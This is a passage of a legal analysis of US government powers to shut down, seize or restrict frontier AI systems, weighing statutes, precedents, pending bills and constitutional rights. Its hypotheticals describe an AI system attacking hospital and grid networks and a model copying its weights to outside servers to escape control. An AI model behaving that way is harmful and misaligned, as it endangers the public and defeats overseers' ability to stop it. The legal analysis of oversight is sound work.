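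If the system in Ohio began targeting the control rooms of electric utilities instead of hospitals, cutting its power would protect the grid, which is the purpose Congress had in mind. Section 215A does not limit the secretary to redirecting electricity. The secretary may give orders to any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure. That covers the utility and may cover a data center large enough to take power directly from the high-voltage grid.

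Unlike section 706, section 215A does not depend on a foreign state, but it does require a malicious act, and a company could argue that only a person can act with malice. If foreign soldiers or criminals were directing the system, that argument would fail and courts would likely uphold the order. If the system had attacked the grid on its own, the outcome would be uncertain, but the order would more likely than not survive, because Congress was plainly trying to protect the grid from hostile intrusions and had no reason to care whether a human chose each target. If the system never threatened the grid, section 215A would not apply.

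A utility could obey the order without stopping the system, because large data centers have backup diesel generators, usually with enough fuel for a day or more, and some AI companies have built their own gas turbines on site. The secretary would also have to order the data center to leave its generators off, and whether that order was legal would depend on whether the data center counted as a "user".

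## What could the president do without a statute?

When no statute fits, government lawyers can argue that the Constitution lets the president act alone. It makes him commander in chief and requires him to see that the laws are carried out, and presidents have long claimed that these duties include a power to protect the country in an emergency. Truman made that claim in 1952 and lost. But the Supreme Court had accepted narrower versions of it in the nineteenth century, and several justices who ruled against Truman wrote that the outcome might be different in a worse emergency.

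The company's lawsuit is also simpler if the president cites no statute, because the company can bring the constitutional claim that the steel companies won. Under *Dalton*, a president who misreads a statute does not usually violate the Constitution. Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim failed in its California case against the Pentagon, but officials in that case had statutes to cite.

### Repelling an attack

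In April 1861, Confederate forces fired on Fort Sumter while Congress was out of session. President Lincoln ordered a blockade of Southern ports, and the navy captured merchant ships, including the *Amy Warwick*, which was carrying coffee from Rio de Janeiro to Richmond. Owners of the ships and cargoes argued that a blockade is an act of war, which only Congress can authorize.

The Supreme Court ruled for the government, 5–4, in the *Prize Cases* (1863). Justice Robert Grier wrote that a president facing an invasion or rebellion is "bound to resist force by force" and need not wait for Congress. He also let the president decide whether the rebellion was serious enough to treat as a war.

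The Prize Cases (1863), which upheld Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, are the best precedent for a president who orders an AI system shut off during an attack, but they are a narrow one. Laws of 1795 and 1807 already let Lincoln use the armed forces against an insurrection, and Congress approved his measures a few months later. He was also using the navy against an enemy's trade, which is very different from telling an American company what to do with its own servers.

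### Protecting the government's own work

*In re Neagle* (1890) concerned a deputy marshal, David Neagle, who was guarding Supreme Court Justice Stephen Field. The attorney general had arranged for the protection after David Terry, a former chief justice of California, threatened Field over a ruling. In August 1889 Terry struck Field, and Neagle shot Terry dead. California arrested Neagle for murder. A federal court could free him only if he had acted under a law of the United States, and no statute directed marshals to guard judges.

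The Supreme Court freed him anyway, 6–2. It held that the president's duty to carry out the laws goes beyond the literal terms of statutes and includes protecting federal officers as they work. The Court also had an alternative ground in a statute that gave marshals in each state the powers of a local sheriff, who could have stopped the assault.

*Neagle* would help the president most if an AI system were breaking into federal courts or air traffic control. It would help less if the victims were private hospitals, since the president would then be protecting the public at large. The case also involved stopping only one man, and nobody in it claimed a power to command a business.

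### What the steel case left open

Hugo Black's opinion in the steel case has no exception for emergencies. Three of the justices who voted with him did not go that far. Harold Burton wrote that the strike was not comparable to "an imminent invasion or threatened attack", and that he was not deciding what a president could do about one. Tom Clark would have let a president act alone in a grave emergency for which Congress had set no procedure. Felix Frankfurter did not decide whether a president could make a seizure for a "short, explicitly temporary period" that would end automatically unless Congress approved it.

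Counting the three dissenters, who would have upheld the seizure, at least six of the nine justices either accepted some emergency power or declined to rule it out. Robert Jackson, by contrast, would give the president great latitude to use force against the outside world, but not to turn it inward over a lawful dispute between companies and workers.

Truman nevertheless lost the steel seizure case during the Korean War. A government lawyer would therefore have to show that an AI emergency was more urgent than a wartime ammunition shortage, or that Congress had left the subject alone, which it had not done with steel.

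### An attack under way

Suppose again that an AI system in an Ohio data center is breaking into hospital networks, and the president orders the building's owner to switch off its chips for three days. He cites only his constitutional powers.

If a foreign military is directing the system, courts would likely uphold the order, with an estimated probability just above two in three. Under section 706 alone, the outcome was uncertain because chips probably don't count as a wire facility. The president's power to repel an attack doesn't depend on that definition, and the order would last only days. Jackson's reasoning also supports the order, since the president would be acting against an enemy abroad, even if the machines were in Ohio.

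If the system escaped from an American company's test and no foreign state was involved, the outcome is uncertain. The president would be relying on *Neagle* and on the doubts of three justices in 1952. If the system had also reached federal computers, his chances would be better than even, and otherwise somewhat worse. The company could also argue that section 706 limits the power over wire communications to war or a threat of war, so claiming it in peacetime would defy Congress.

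The government would also have to explain why it did not go to a judge first. In April 2021 the FBI got a warrant from a federal court in Houston and used it to delete hackers' code from hundreds of private servers without asking their owners. A judge can issue a warrant within hours. If officials had the time and evidence to get one, a court would be less willing to find that the president had to act alone.

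### A warning of catastrophe within days

Now suppose that no harm has occurred yet. Engineers at an AI company report that a model used internally has been copying pieces of its weights to outside servers. Federal experts think it will have a complete working copy in four days. The company's leaders disagree and refuse to take the model offline, so the president orders them to disconnect it for ten days.

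This order has a somewhat less than even chance of surviving a court challenge. Burton's words cover a "threatened attack", and an emergency power is of little use if the president must wait for the damage before using it. But Truman's case also rested on a forecast, and he lost even though several senior officials supported it in sworn statements. A judge would examine closely who was making the prediction here and whether anyone outside the government agreed. The engineers' report would matter more than the experts' opinion, because it describes something that had already begun.

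Evidence that a foreign intelligence service controlled the outside servers would raise the president's chance of winning in court above 50%. So would writing the order to expire automatically and sending it to Congress the same day. Lincoln called Congress into session and asked it to approve what he had done, and Congress approved it.

A president's order without a statute becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts. Congress can move quickly when it wants to, as it did when it passed the law authorizing force within three days of the September 11 attacks. If a ten-day order were extended to sixty days, the company could argue that Congress had time to authorize it and did not.

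### A general fear about a training run

In the last situation, officials believe a training run may produce a dangerous model in the coming months. No test has shown an immediate danger, and no foreign power is involved. The president orders the company to stop the run until further notice.

This order would have less than a one in ten chance of surviving a court challenge. It is weaker than Truman's steel seizure order in almost every respect. Truman was trying to supply an army already at war, while this president would be regulating an industry because of what it might do, which is ordinarily a legislature's job. Even if Congress had been silent, the president would need a constitutional power of his own, and the powers to repel attacks and protect federal officers don't extend to a risk months away.

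### Seizing a laboratory

A government claims more power by taking over a laboratory than by ordering a shutdown, because it takes control of everything the company owns and does. *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, a 2023 essay in The New Republic, argued that a president could take partial control of AI companies on his own authority by appointing government directors to their boards. The directors would have access to every internal document and some say over whether projects were safe. The essay distinguished this plan from the steel seizure because AI companies, unlike steelmakers, might be creating a threat to the state itself. It also argued that the plan was a way of gathering intelligence and would leave the companies in private hands.

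The point about the threat has some force, because Burton drew a similar distinction. But the essay relied on an estimated 5 percent chance of human extinction at some unknown date, which is very different from an imminent attack. The point about ownership is weak, because Truman did not take title to the steel mills either, and he left the companies' presidents in charge. The essay's last resort, which would apply only after the president had lost in court, was for him to ignore the Supreme Court's ruling, as Lincoln defied a ruling by Chief Justice Roger Taney in 1861.

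A better precedent for seizure dates from June 1941, when President Roosevelt sent the army to take over a strikebound aircraft factory in California, six months before the United States entered the Second World War. Jackson defended that seizure as attorney general, and in 1952 he explained why Truman's was different. He wrote that the aircraft company had direct contracts to supply the government and that its plant was full of government-owned machinery and materials. Congress had also recently authorized the seizure of plants that refused defense orders. An AI laboratory that works for the Pentagon also has direct contracts, but its model weights and most of its equipment belong to the company or its cloud provider.

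The Selective Service Act, a law of that kind still in force, lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill an order for articles or materials for the armed forces. The government might cite it against a developer that defied such an order, but it would have to show that access to a model, or a copy of one, is an "article" or "material", and that the government needed the plant to produce it. The law doesn't let the president take a plant to shut it down. In an AI case, it would probably mainly help the company, because Congress has said when the president may seize a plant, and seizing one in other circumstances would put him in tier three, as it did Truman.

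Courts would likely strike down an open-ended seizure of a laboratory, whatever the reason for it. They might uphold a seizure of a few days if foreign agents inside the company controlled the weights and were using them in an attack. Even then, the government would do better with a temporary freeze under IEEPA or a warrant for the servers, because existing law authorizes both. If executives merely defied an earlier order, officials could ask a judge to enforce it. If a court upheld a seizure, the government might still have to compensate the company.

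### Silence or refusal?

No statute expressly authorizes or forbids a presidential order to halt an AI system. The government would argue that this silence puts its order in tier two. It could also cite *Dames & Moore*, in which the Court read a broad emergency statute as a sign that Congress accepted similar action that the statute did not itself authorize.

The company would answer that Congress has already passed laws limiting related powers. It let the general power to requisition property lapse in 1953, limited the power over wires to war, required a foreign interest under IEEPA and set terms for seizing plants. On August 4, 2026, five Democratic senators also sent the administration a letter demanding answers about its treatment of new models, which Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)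 describes as unpredictable. Five senators don't speak for all of Congress, but their letter makes it harder to argue that Congress has accepted what officials have done over the last few months.

Which tier applies probably depends on the order. A seizure belongs in tier three, because Congress has dealt with seizures repeatedly. A short shutdown during an attack fits tier two better, because Congress didn't write any of these laws to settle what a president may do when software attacks hospitals. An order to halt a training run could fall in either tier, and it would fail in court under both.

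### The bills before Congress

Congress may soon make much of this argument obsolete. Three serious bills on frontier AI were in circulation in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed emergency power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original July version. Section 8 of that text, in Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the commerce secretary suspend all or part of a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will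 materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident would have to involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without warning if the danger left no time for it. The order would take effect on delivery and last at most 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only by making new findings on the current facts. Orders would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer continue, which could include its cloud provider. They would normally cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. Willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

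Trahan revised the bill in November, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The bill would set no binding federal safety standards, but Hashim and colleagues list it among those that would let the government block a model.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would do much of the checking.

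The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Jacobs said it includes "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the commerce secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Federal officials could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or what goes into building them. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect after 18 months.

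### What unpassed bills prove

A company fighting an order would cite the many legislators trying to create this power as evidence that the president doesn't already have it. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have required safety evaluations before advanced models entered commerce (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

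The steel case is the company's best precedent. Frankfurter treated Congress's rejection of a seizure amendment in 1947 as almost equal to a written ban. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned likewise in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government asked the courts to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. He stressed that Congress had twice refused to give the president the power he was claiming.

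But in 1947 Congress chose another way to handle the same strikes, and it has made no comparable choice about AI. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes this to a lack of consensus and Trump's opposition to regulation. A judge couldn't infer from either reason what Congress thinks the president may already do. Some of the bills don't concern the president's power. The AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

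The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration had claimed power over cigarettes under a 1938 law on drugs and medical devices, and the Court rejected the claim, 5–4. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion relied on six tobacco laws that Congress had passed since 1965, while the agency was telling Congress that it had no such power. In those laws, Congress regulated cigarettes in other ways and assumed that they would stay on sale. Congress had also rejected several bills that would have given the agency this power, but O'Connor wrote that the Court was not relying on those rejections.

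No set of federal AI laws plays that role yet. An unpassed bill can also be read in opposite ways, since some legislators may vote against a power because they think the president already has it. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will die automatically, whatever its members think of it. The pending bills should therefore do little to move an order from tier two to tier three. They could do more harm to a president who cites an old statute, because in *Biden v. Nebraska* the Court mentioned the dozens of student-loan bills Congress had considered as a sign of the question's importance, which is part of the major questions test.

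If a floor vote stripped an emergency shutdown power from a bill that then became law, a later president would be in almost exactly Truman's position.

### What passage would change

If Congress passed any of the three bills, an order that met that bill's conditions would move to tier one. The company could still argue that the secretary had misjudged the evidence or violated its constitutional rights, but it could no longer argue that Congress had not given him the power. Congress ended the tobacco dispute this way in 2009, when it gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes.

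The bills would authorize different orders. The July FRONTIER text would cover the attack in Ohio if the damage was large enough, and probably the model about to escape. It would not cover a general fear about a training run, because that danger is neither present nor impending. MONITOR requires approval for releases, so on its own it would not stop a training run either. The SAFE AI draft comes closest to stopping one, because it limits how quickly capabilities may grow.

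The July FRONTIER text would also take power away from the president by making section 8 the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would count as permission unless it expressly mentioned section 8. A president who skipped the bill's procedures and relied on his own authority would then be in tier three. He could probably win only by showing that he was repelling an attack, because that is the one power here that Congress may be unable to take from him.

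Whether that clause applies depends on the reason officials give, so it might not cover a letter like Lutnick's in June, which cited foreign military intelligence. It also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the bill would let Commerce raise that threshold but not lower it. If a smaller model turned out to be dangerous, the government would again have to rely on the older statutes and the president's own powers.

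## Which constitutional rights could defeat an authorized order?

If Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act and the president follows it exactly, his order belongs in tier one, but that establishes only that he had the power to give it. The Bill of Rights limits Congress as well as the president, so the company can still win by showing that the order violated one of its rights.

An AI company would rely mainly on three rights. The First Amendment protects speech. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and forbids it to deprive anyone of property without due process (fair procedure).

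### Is a model speech?

Judges first ask whether the First Amendment applies, then how strong the government's justification must be. If officials restrict speech because of its topic or message, judges apply strict scrutiny. The government must then have a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than that interest requires, and it usually loses. If the reason for the restriction has nothing to do with the message, as with a limit on loudspeakers, judges apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest and a restriction that doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

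The cases on computer code began with encryption. In the 1990s, exporting encryption software required a license. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. A trial judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the full court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the export rules before a new ruling.

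Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges must consider what the code does when somebody runs it.

Courts have decided most later cases on that qualification. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. Mark and Scher cite similar rulings on software for simulating a nuclear reactor and on computer files for making guns.

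Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train and run a model, but not its weights. Engineers read, teach and argue about algorithms, while nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, which they write that the appeals court in Bernstein's case refused to protect. That overstates the ruling, since the panel expressed no opinion on object code. The judges in the DVD case also wrote that a novel encoded in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English.

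Mark and Scher are probably still right that weights get less protection, because people download weights to run them, not to read them as they would an encoded novel.

A model's answers have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection. Mark and Scher think the amendment protects them as the user's speech, though not as the model's own. Barthold (2026) goes further in *AI + 1A*, arguing that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that a developer exercises editorial control when it chooses training data, sets a model's goals and designs its safeguards.

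Barthold relies on the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) for editorial control. Texas had barred the largest social media companies from removing or demoting posts based on viewpoint. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a company expresses itself when it decides which posts belong in its feed, even if other people wrote them and an algorithm does the sorting. Texas could not override those decisions to get a balance of opinion it preferred. The justices sent the case back because the lower courts had not considered everything the law covered.

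The ruling leaves open how the First Amendment applies to AI. Kagan did not address feeds that simply give users whatever they seem to want. Justice Barrett asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a company tells an AI model to remove "hateful" posts and lets the model decide what is hateful. A developer would face the same question about nearly every sentence its model writes.

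### Ending public access

Suppose officials order a developer to withdraw a model that has helped attackers break into hospital computer systems. They would say they are regulating what the model does rather than what it expresses, since commands sent to a server don't persuade anyone. A judge would probably agree and apply intermediate scrutiny.

The developer would reply that the order also cuts off all the model's harmless output, including its answers about medicine and politics. The developer's customers could make the same argument in their own lawsuit, as WeChat's users did in 2020. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi quotes Dean Ball, who co-wrote *Kicking the Tires*. Ball calls First Amendment questions the most important legal questions in AI and asks who outside the laboratories could bring First Amendment suits.

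The government's best precedent is the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The Court unanimously upheld a law that banned American companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and it accepted that an effective ban would burden 170 million American users. But Congress's goal of stopping China from collecting those users' data was unrelated to what anyone said on the app, so the Court applied only intermediate scrutiny, which the law satisfied.

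The opinion helps a president less than it first appears to. The justices deferred to predictions made by Congress, which had passed the law by 352 votes to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. Under a general AI statute, an official rather than Congress would choose which model to shut off. TikTok's owner was also subject to the laws of a foreign adversary, and the Court warned that a law aimed at any other speaker would need separate consideration. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but had serious doubts that the law was content-neutral.

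The ban also let TikTok stay if its owner sold it. An AI order would resemble the ban more closely if the developer could restore the model after fixing the problem. Once the developer has a working filter, as Anthropic did by the end of June 2026, keeping the whole model offline is much harder to justify.

If the danger is the information itself, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, the order would probably face strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think the government could still win, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). There the Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes, without proof that an attack was imminent. That ruling helps establish a compelling interest, but officials would still have to show why they must close an entire model to block one kind of answer.

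If real attacks had occurred, an order to withdraw a model for a few weeks would likely survive a free-speech claim, but it is uncertain whether an open-ended order based on the model's dangerous answers would.

### Halting a private training run

During a training run, the developer is not yet communicating with the public. An order to shut down the chips would leave the developer's engineers free to publish their algorithms and argue about them. Barthold would answer that choosing a model's data and goals is already editorial work, and that a newspaper would surely object to an order to stop its presses.

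The newspaper comparison has some support. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on large quantities of ink and paper because it fell almost entirely on newspapers. But in 1986 the Court let New York close a bookstore where customers were meeting prostitutes, without applying First Amendment scrutiny, because the closure had nothing to do with the books. An order limited to AI developers singles out companies that produce language, much as the ink tax singled out newspapers, but if the unfinished model can hack into power stations, the reason for stopping it is closer to the reason for closing the bookstore.

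This is the weakest of the developer's speech claims, and courts would likely reject it. The claim would be much stronger if the record showed that officials expected to dislike the finished model's politics. It would also be stronger if they were punishing the company for criticizing them. Reason's *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the Pentagon had probably punished Anthropic for such criticism.

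### Forbidding publication of the weights

An order that forbids speech in advance is a prior restraint. Judges distrust it more than a punishment imposed afterward, because the public may never learn what the government suppressed.

In the leading case, the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused, 6–3, to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and lawyers often treat his words as the test.

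The government did meet that test once, in a trial court. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Unlike in 1971, the government could point to a statute that restricted the information. About six months later a newspaper printed much the same information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the judge had been right.

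A developer about to publish the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon would be in a similar position to *The Progressive*. The damage would be irreparable, because nobody can recall published weights. Officials would find it harder to show that the damage was direct and immediate, since somebody would still have to download the model, get usable instructions from it and carry them out. Mark and Scher warn that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. Officials would need test results showing what a novice could do with the model.

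Mark and Scher think that a standing licensing system would be easier to defend, whether it covered published weights or API access. Courts allow some licensing of expression if officials apply clear standards, decide promptly, bear the burden of justifying a refusal, and accept review by a judge. The last three requirements come largely from a 1965 case about film censorship in Maryland. An emergency order against one named release looks more like the orders the government sought against newspapers than a licensing system, but officials would still be wise to include the same safeguards.

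This matters only if weights are speech, and they may not be. Courts would therefore likely uphold a short ban on publishing weights if the government had strong test results. It is uncertain whether they would uphold an indefinite ban based on a general fear. They would likely strike down a ban on publishing a research paper about the training method, because a paper is plainly speech. Mark and Scher agree that the full prior-restraint test would apply to such a ban.

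### Changing a model's values

A developer's speech claim is strongest when the government tells the developer what values its model should have. Under *Moody*, officials may not alter a private speaker's product to get a mix of opinions they prefer. The claim is still uncertain because Justice Barrett has asked whether text written by a model reflects a human choice.

*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) suggests that the way Anthropic trains Claude links the model's refusals to human decisions. Anthropic's employees write a long document, which they call a constitution, and train Claude on it to shape its character. One researcher, the philosopher Amanda Askell, wrote most of the text. When Claude refuses to help with mass surveillance, Anthropic can point to people who decided that it should refuse and wrote down why. A developer that gave its model no written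 principles would find this link harder to prove.

xAI made a similar argument in April 2026, when it sued Colorado over a law requiring developers to take reasonable care that AI systems used for important decisions, such as hiring, do not discriminate. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes xAI's complaint that developers would have to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". The company calls developing a model an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

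A magistrate judge suspended enforcement later that month after a joint motion by xAI, Colorado and the US Justice Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The suspension was therefore not a ruling on free speech. But a judge refused xAI's request to block a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

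The government would answer that much of what a model does for a customer is not the developer's message. In 2006 the Supreme Court let Congress cut funding to universities whose law schools kept military recruiters out, because a school that hosts a recruiter is not endorsing the recruiter's views. A version of Claude that sorts supply records on a classified network is arguably not speaking for Anthropic either. Rozenshtein considers it unsettled whether forcing a developer to remove a model's safeguards would compel the developer to express values it rejects.

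Mark and Scher distinguish censoring a model's opinions from preventing dangerous conduct. Their example of censorship is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. They think making a model refuse to give instructions for a biological weapon is closer to regulating conduct. But they concede the line is hard to draw, partly because training has side effects. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it sometimes became malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. A developer could argue that even a narrow change might alter the character it chose for its model.

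Courts would likely uphold an order to add a safeguard against a specific kind of attack. It is uncertain whether an order to remove a moral limit for military use would survive the speech claim alone, even if Congress has clearly authorized compelled retraining. Courts would likely strike down an order to change the model's political or moral views for public users, which has about a one in twenty chance of surviving.

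### When the government must pay

A company that loses a free speech challenge may still be entitled to compensation. If the government physically takes over or uses property, it almost always owes the owner the market value. If it only restricts what the owner may do with the property, it usually owes nothing, unless the restriction is so severe that a court treats it as a taking too.

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take property but requires it to pay compensation, so the duty to pay does not normally make the order unlawful. The Supreme Court explained in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that judges have no reason to block a taking when the owner can sue for compensation. A company would usually sue in the Court of Federal Claims, often years after the emergency. Truman's lawyers told the steel companies to seek compensation instead of an injunction, but the justices doubted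 that the companies could recover anything for an unauthorized seizure, a doubt that does not apply when Congress has authorized the order.

In 1943 the government seized the country's coal mines to avert a strike. At the Pewee Coal Company's mine in Tennessee, the managers stayed in charge but had to work as government agents, fly the American flag and put up signs marking the mine as federal property. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that the takeover had been only symbolic. It found a real taking and upheld an award of $2,241.26 for losses from a government-ordered wage increase.

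In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to compensate oil companies for depots the US Army destroyed in December 1941 to keep approaching Japanese troops from using them in Manila. The Army later paid the companies only for fuel and vehicles. The Court cited an old rule that officials may pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading through a city.

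*United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) arose from the wartime order that closed the gold mines. The owners lost their income for the rest of the war, but the Court held that this was not a taking because the government had never occupied or used the mines. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that closing a mine completely was in substance the same as seizing it temporarily.

### A cluster, a model and a training run

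If the Energy Department takes over the 50,000-chip cluster in Texas for six weeks, it owes a fair rent under *Pewee*. At an assumed market price of $3 per chip per hour, the rent for those 1,008 hours is 50,000 × 1,008 × $3, or about $151 million. A rated order at the usual price would produce the same payment without a lawsuit.

The $151 million would go to the cloud provider, and the developer whose training run lost the chips would probably get nothing from the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output during the First World War, including steel that another company had a contract to buy at a good price. The Court held that the government had taken the steel, not the buyer's contract.

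If the government instead ordered the same chips to stand idle for the same six weeks, *Central Eureka* suggests that it would owe nothing, although the provider or its customer would lose just as much. The developer could argue that a complete halt is a taking, especially after it has spent heavily on the run. But in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and the developer's case against a six-week halt would be weaker. Only a long or permanent ban would give the developer a serious chance of compensation.

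The law on compensation for a deleted model is less settled. If foreign soldiers were about to capture the only copy of the weights, an order to destroy it would resemble *Caltex*, and the government would probably owe nothing. The old rule about fires might also cover deleting a model that was attacking hospitals. But if disconnecting the servers would have stopped the attack just as well, the developer could argue that officials did not need to delete it. If an agency kept a copy, it would almost certainly have to pay for it, because the Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984.

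### Acting first and holding a hearing afterward

Due process normally requires the government to give an owner notice and a hearing before it takes away property. To claim this protection, a company must have a protected property interest. Mark and Scher doubt that a developer has one in a model it has not yet made, but a company with trained weights and paying customers plainly has one. To decide how much procedure is due, judges weigh the importance of the owner's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far additional safeguards would reduce it, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government.

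In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing later. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy poultry that inspectors thought had rotted, and ruled that the owner could sue afterward if they were wrong. A closer precedent for AI is a 1981 decision upholding a law that let inspectors immediately close a strip mine that put the public in imminent danger. The owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. Mark and Scher think courts would accept the same sequence for a dangerous model if the government has evidence of an impending emergency.

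If the hearing comes after the order takes effect, it must come quickly. In 1979 the Supreme Court faulted New York for suspending a racehorse trainer for 15 days without guaranteeing him a prompt hearing. A company ordered to take its model offline could reasonably demand a hearing within about a week, before an official who had not written the order.

A fair hearing also depends on proper notice. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind-farm sites near a Navy training area in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that officials should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court did not require them to reveal classified evidence, and it did not rule that Ralls could keep the sites. An AI company could therefore demand a written order that names the model and the legal authority, describes the danger in enough detail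 for the company to respond, and lists the conditions for lifting the order.

By that measure, Commerce probably gave Anthropic inadequate notice in June 2026, if the company is right that officials offered only verbal evidence. Perez notes that Anthropic agreed the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". If a judge had agreed that the notice was inadequate, Commerce could still have fixed the problem by giving its reasons and hearing Anthropic's reply.

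Because Commerce restricted only Anthropic's models, the company might also have cited the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, which forbids officials to single out one company without a rational reason. Mark and Scher think such a claim is highly unlikely to succeed, since almost any documented safety concern would count as one.

### How the three rights rank

Free speech is the right most likely to block an authorized order permanently, because the government cannot cure a violation by paying compensation or holding a hearing. A free speech challenge could defeat an order about a model's opinions or about publishing research, but it is unlikely to defeat a short shutdown during an attack.

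A company that raised a due process claim might well win a hearing, but officials could usually hold one and then issue the same order again. The claim could still defeat the order in practice if a judge suspended it during the few days when it mattered.

Property rights are the least likely to defeat an authorized order. If Congress has authorized the order and owners can sue for compensation, a takings claim alone has almost no chance of blocking it. Such claims may mainly affect which order officials choose, since the government would have to pay to use a cluster but might owe nothing for making it stand idle.

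## How closely, and how fast, would judges examine the emergency?

Judges almost never reject a president's claim that an emergency exists. They are much more willing to decide what a statute means, whether officials followed its procedures, and whether officials gave their real reason for acting. A company fighting an AI order would usually do better to concede the danger and argue that the law does not allow this response to it. The company would also need a quick ruling, because an order that lasts three weeks may achieve its purpose before any court finishes reviewing it.

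### Whether an emergency exists

The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency, and no court appears to have struck down a declaration under it because the emergency was not real. Courts deferred to presidents on such questions long before the act. During the War of 1812, a New York militiaman, Jacob Mott, ignored a call-up, and a court-martial fined him $96. Mott argued, among other things, that nobody had shown any actual danger of invasion. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court held that Congress had left it to the president alone to decide whether that danger existed. Justice Joseph Story thought a call-up could not work if every soldier could demand evidence of the danger before obeying.

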